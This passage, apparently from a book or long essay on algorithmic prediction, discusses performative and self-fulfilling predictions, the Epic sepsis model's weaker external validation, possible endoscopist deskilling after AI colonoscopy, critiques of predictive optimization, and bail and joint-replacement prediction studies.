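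That argument depends on the help working equally well for both sets of students. The school model also misses struggling students at good schools, but it can guide spending on smaller classes or better buildings as well as individual tutoring. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on whole schools or districts was a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation rates. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

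### Predictions that change what they predict

If Wisconsin's schools had gotten every student labeled high-risk to graduate, the labels would have looked wrong. Perdomo and other colleagues had studied this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if people's response to it changes the outcome it is about.

When a prediction determines who gets help, it may be impossible to make a correct one. Suppose 40% of a group will drop out without help and 20% with it, and a school helps every group with a predicted dropout rate above 30%. If the prediction is 40%, the group gets help and 20% drop out. If it is 20%, the group gets no help and 40% drop out. A developer who retrained the model on each year's results would alternate between the two predictions and be wrong every year.

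More than one prediction may also be correct. Suppose 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 40% without it, and a hospital treats only patients with a predicted survival rate above 50%. If the prediction is 60%, the hospital treats the patients and 60% survive. If it is 40%, the hospital doesn't treat them and 40% survive. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the prediction of 40% leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients.

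Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a hospital could adopt a harmful model and then find evidence that it works. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these were the patients radiotherapy was helping, because it works better on fast-growing tumours.

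The table adds made-up survival figures after six months, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | Treated, 60 survive | Treated, 60 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | Treated, 40 survive | Untreated, 20 survive |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. After the change, 60 of the 80 survivors (75%) have slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who die (67%) have fast-growing ones, so the AUC is 71%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, although the hospital's change caused 20 more deaths.

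A useful model can also appear to get worse because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat everyone in it, and only 15 of them have a heart attack. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar heart attack rates. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw the model, even though the treatment it guided had prevented 25 heart attacks.

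Checking calibration would reveal a change in both examples. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. The heart attack model predicted that 40% of patients would have a heart attack, but only 15% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect, so a model that is still perfectly calibrated has had no effect on outcomes.

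These results assume that a model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations with ordinary-sized treatment effects, Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful self-fulfilling models didn't require extreme conditions. They don't document a hospital where such a model caused harm, but they note that doctors use scores to avoid overtreating small-cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. To test whether a model helps, they recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

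### The same model in another hospital

Sometimes a model predicts less well in use than in its developer's tests. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a statistical model to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early antibiotics can save lives. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

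*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

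The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. An ideal user who knew only whether the model had issued an alert would benefit from that information only if the probability of sepsis at which they would act was between about 5% and 12%. Clinicians also had other information and were already treating many of these patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alerts.

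The two AUCs differ partly because the two sides counted different cases as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The problem was therefore partly a wrong target, as with health costs. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a later study also found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

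Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the low AUC could also mean the model helped some patients. If staff prevented sepsis in patients with high scores, those scores would look like false alarms. An AUC can't show whether this happened.

The 2021 results are for an old version of the model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but a hospital would still need to test whether the new alerts lead to earlier treatment.

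### Detection without AI after routine use

The people who use a system can change too. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

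The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. If so, this happened quickly, even though all 19 were experienced.

But the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have been different. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the original 28.4%. Doctors may have lost skill, lowering their detection rate without AI by six percentage points, while using AI raised it by only three. In that case, introducing AI made detection worse overall. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas and the doctors may have lost no skill. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

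A comparison with centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped. If their detection rates had stayed the same over those months, a general change in patients would be a less likely explanation. But centres that choose to adopt AI may differ from those that don't, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for a longer period would give much stronger evidence.

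### The case against predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that problems like these are reasons to reject a whole class of systems. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and making decisions about them based on those predictions.

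Developers justify such predictive systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues describe seven problems that undermine these claims. Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, the measured target may differ from what people care about, and the training data may not match the setting where people use the system. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and errors may fall more heavily on some groups. People may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Giving everyone a fair chance to contest a decision takes staff and time, which reduces the promised savings.

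"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight systems that use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, chosen after a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. The paper's objections to this kind of decision-making apply to all eight, and redesigning the systems wouldn't easily remove them. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

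The premise about redesign seems too strong for some of the problems, since Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group just by changing the target. The premise about unpredictability has mixed support. Perdomo and colleagues argue that dropout in Wisconsin is foreseeable, and graduation rates differ widely across the three risk groups, but most of the students labelled high-risk graduated. Wang and colleagues chose their eight cases for being particularly consequential, so the cases can't show how common the problems are among systems in general.

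The conclusion about the burden of proof is harder to assess. A judge who refuses to release a defendant is also making a prediction, usually without publishing an error rate. If evidence is required only for the algorithm, a worse human practice may continue by default. But an algorithm can apply the same error to thousands of people at once, which is a good reason to ask for evidence before introducing it.

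### Decisions that mostly need a prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues offer joint replacement as an example of a decision that depends mostly on prediction. A new hip or knee improves a patient's life, but only after months of painful recovery, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Among 98,090 older Americans who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. For the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 43.5% in the paper's table but 56% in its text.

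Kleinberg and colleagues calculated what would happen if the operations planned for the riskiest 10% went instead to eligible patients of average risk. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but 38,533 people who would have survived the year would have to wait. They also checked whether the riskiest patients needed surgery more, and found that these patients had seen doctors for joint pain about as often as the others. Doctors know roughly what the operation does, so the main uncertainty is whether the patient will live long enough to benefit. A better prediction directly reduces that uncertainty, but someone still has to decide whether it is fair to make so many people wait.

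Bail is a more disputed case. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They estimated that using it to decide whom to release could reduce crime by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to about 42% with no more crime. The gains covered every category of crime, including violent crime, and were possible while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. The algorithm could improve on judges' decisions partly because judges seemed to treat irrelevant details as informative.

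The selective-labels problem from the Dane County trial arises here too. The researchers got around it by comparing strict judges with more lenient ones. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 commit a crime. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. Researchers know what the other 800 did, because the lenient judge released them. If only 90 of them committed a crime, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

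The causal question is easier here because a person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. But jail has other effects, such as job loss, and a prediction doesn't show whether a reminder or a free bus ticket would have got the person to court. So the calculation supports changing how people are chosen for jail, but it doesn't show that jail is the best response to a high risk.

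Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found a "free lunch" in all four, meaning large benefits at no net cost to the government. They call for more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion of these programmes.

The bail estimates also assume that the algorithm's choices would take effect. In the Dane County trial, judges could ignore a different risk score, and seeing it made no clear difference to their errors. New York's release records can't show how much of the estimated gain would remain if judges could overrule the algorithm, because none of those judges had seen its predictions.
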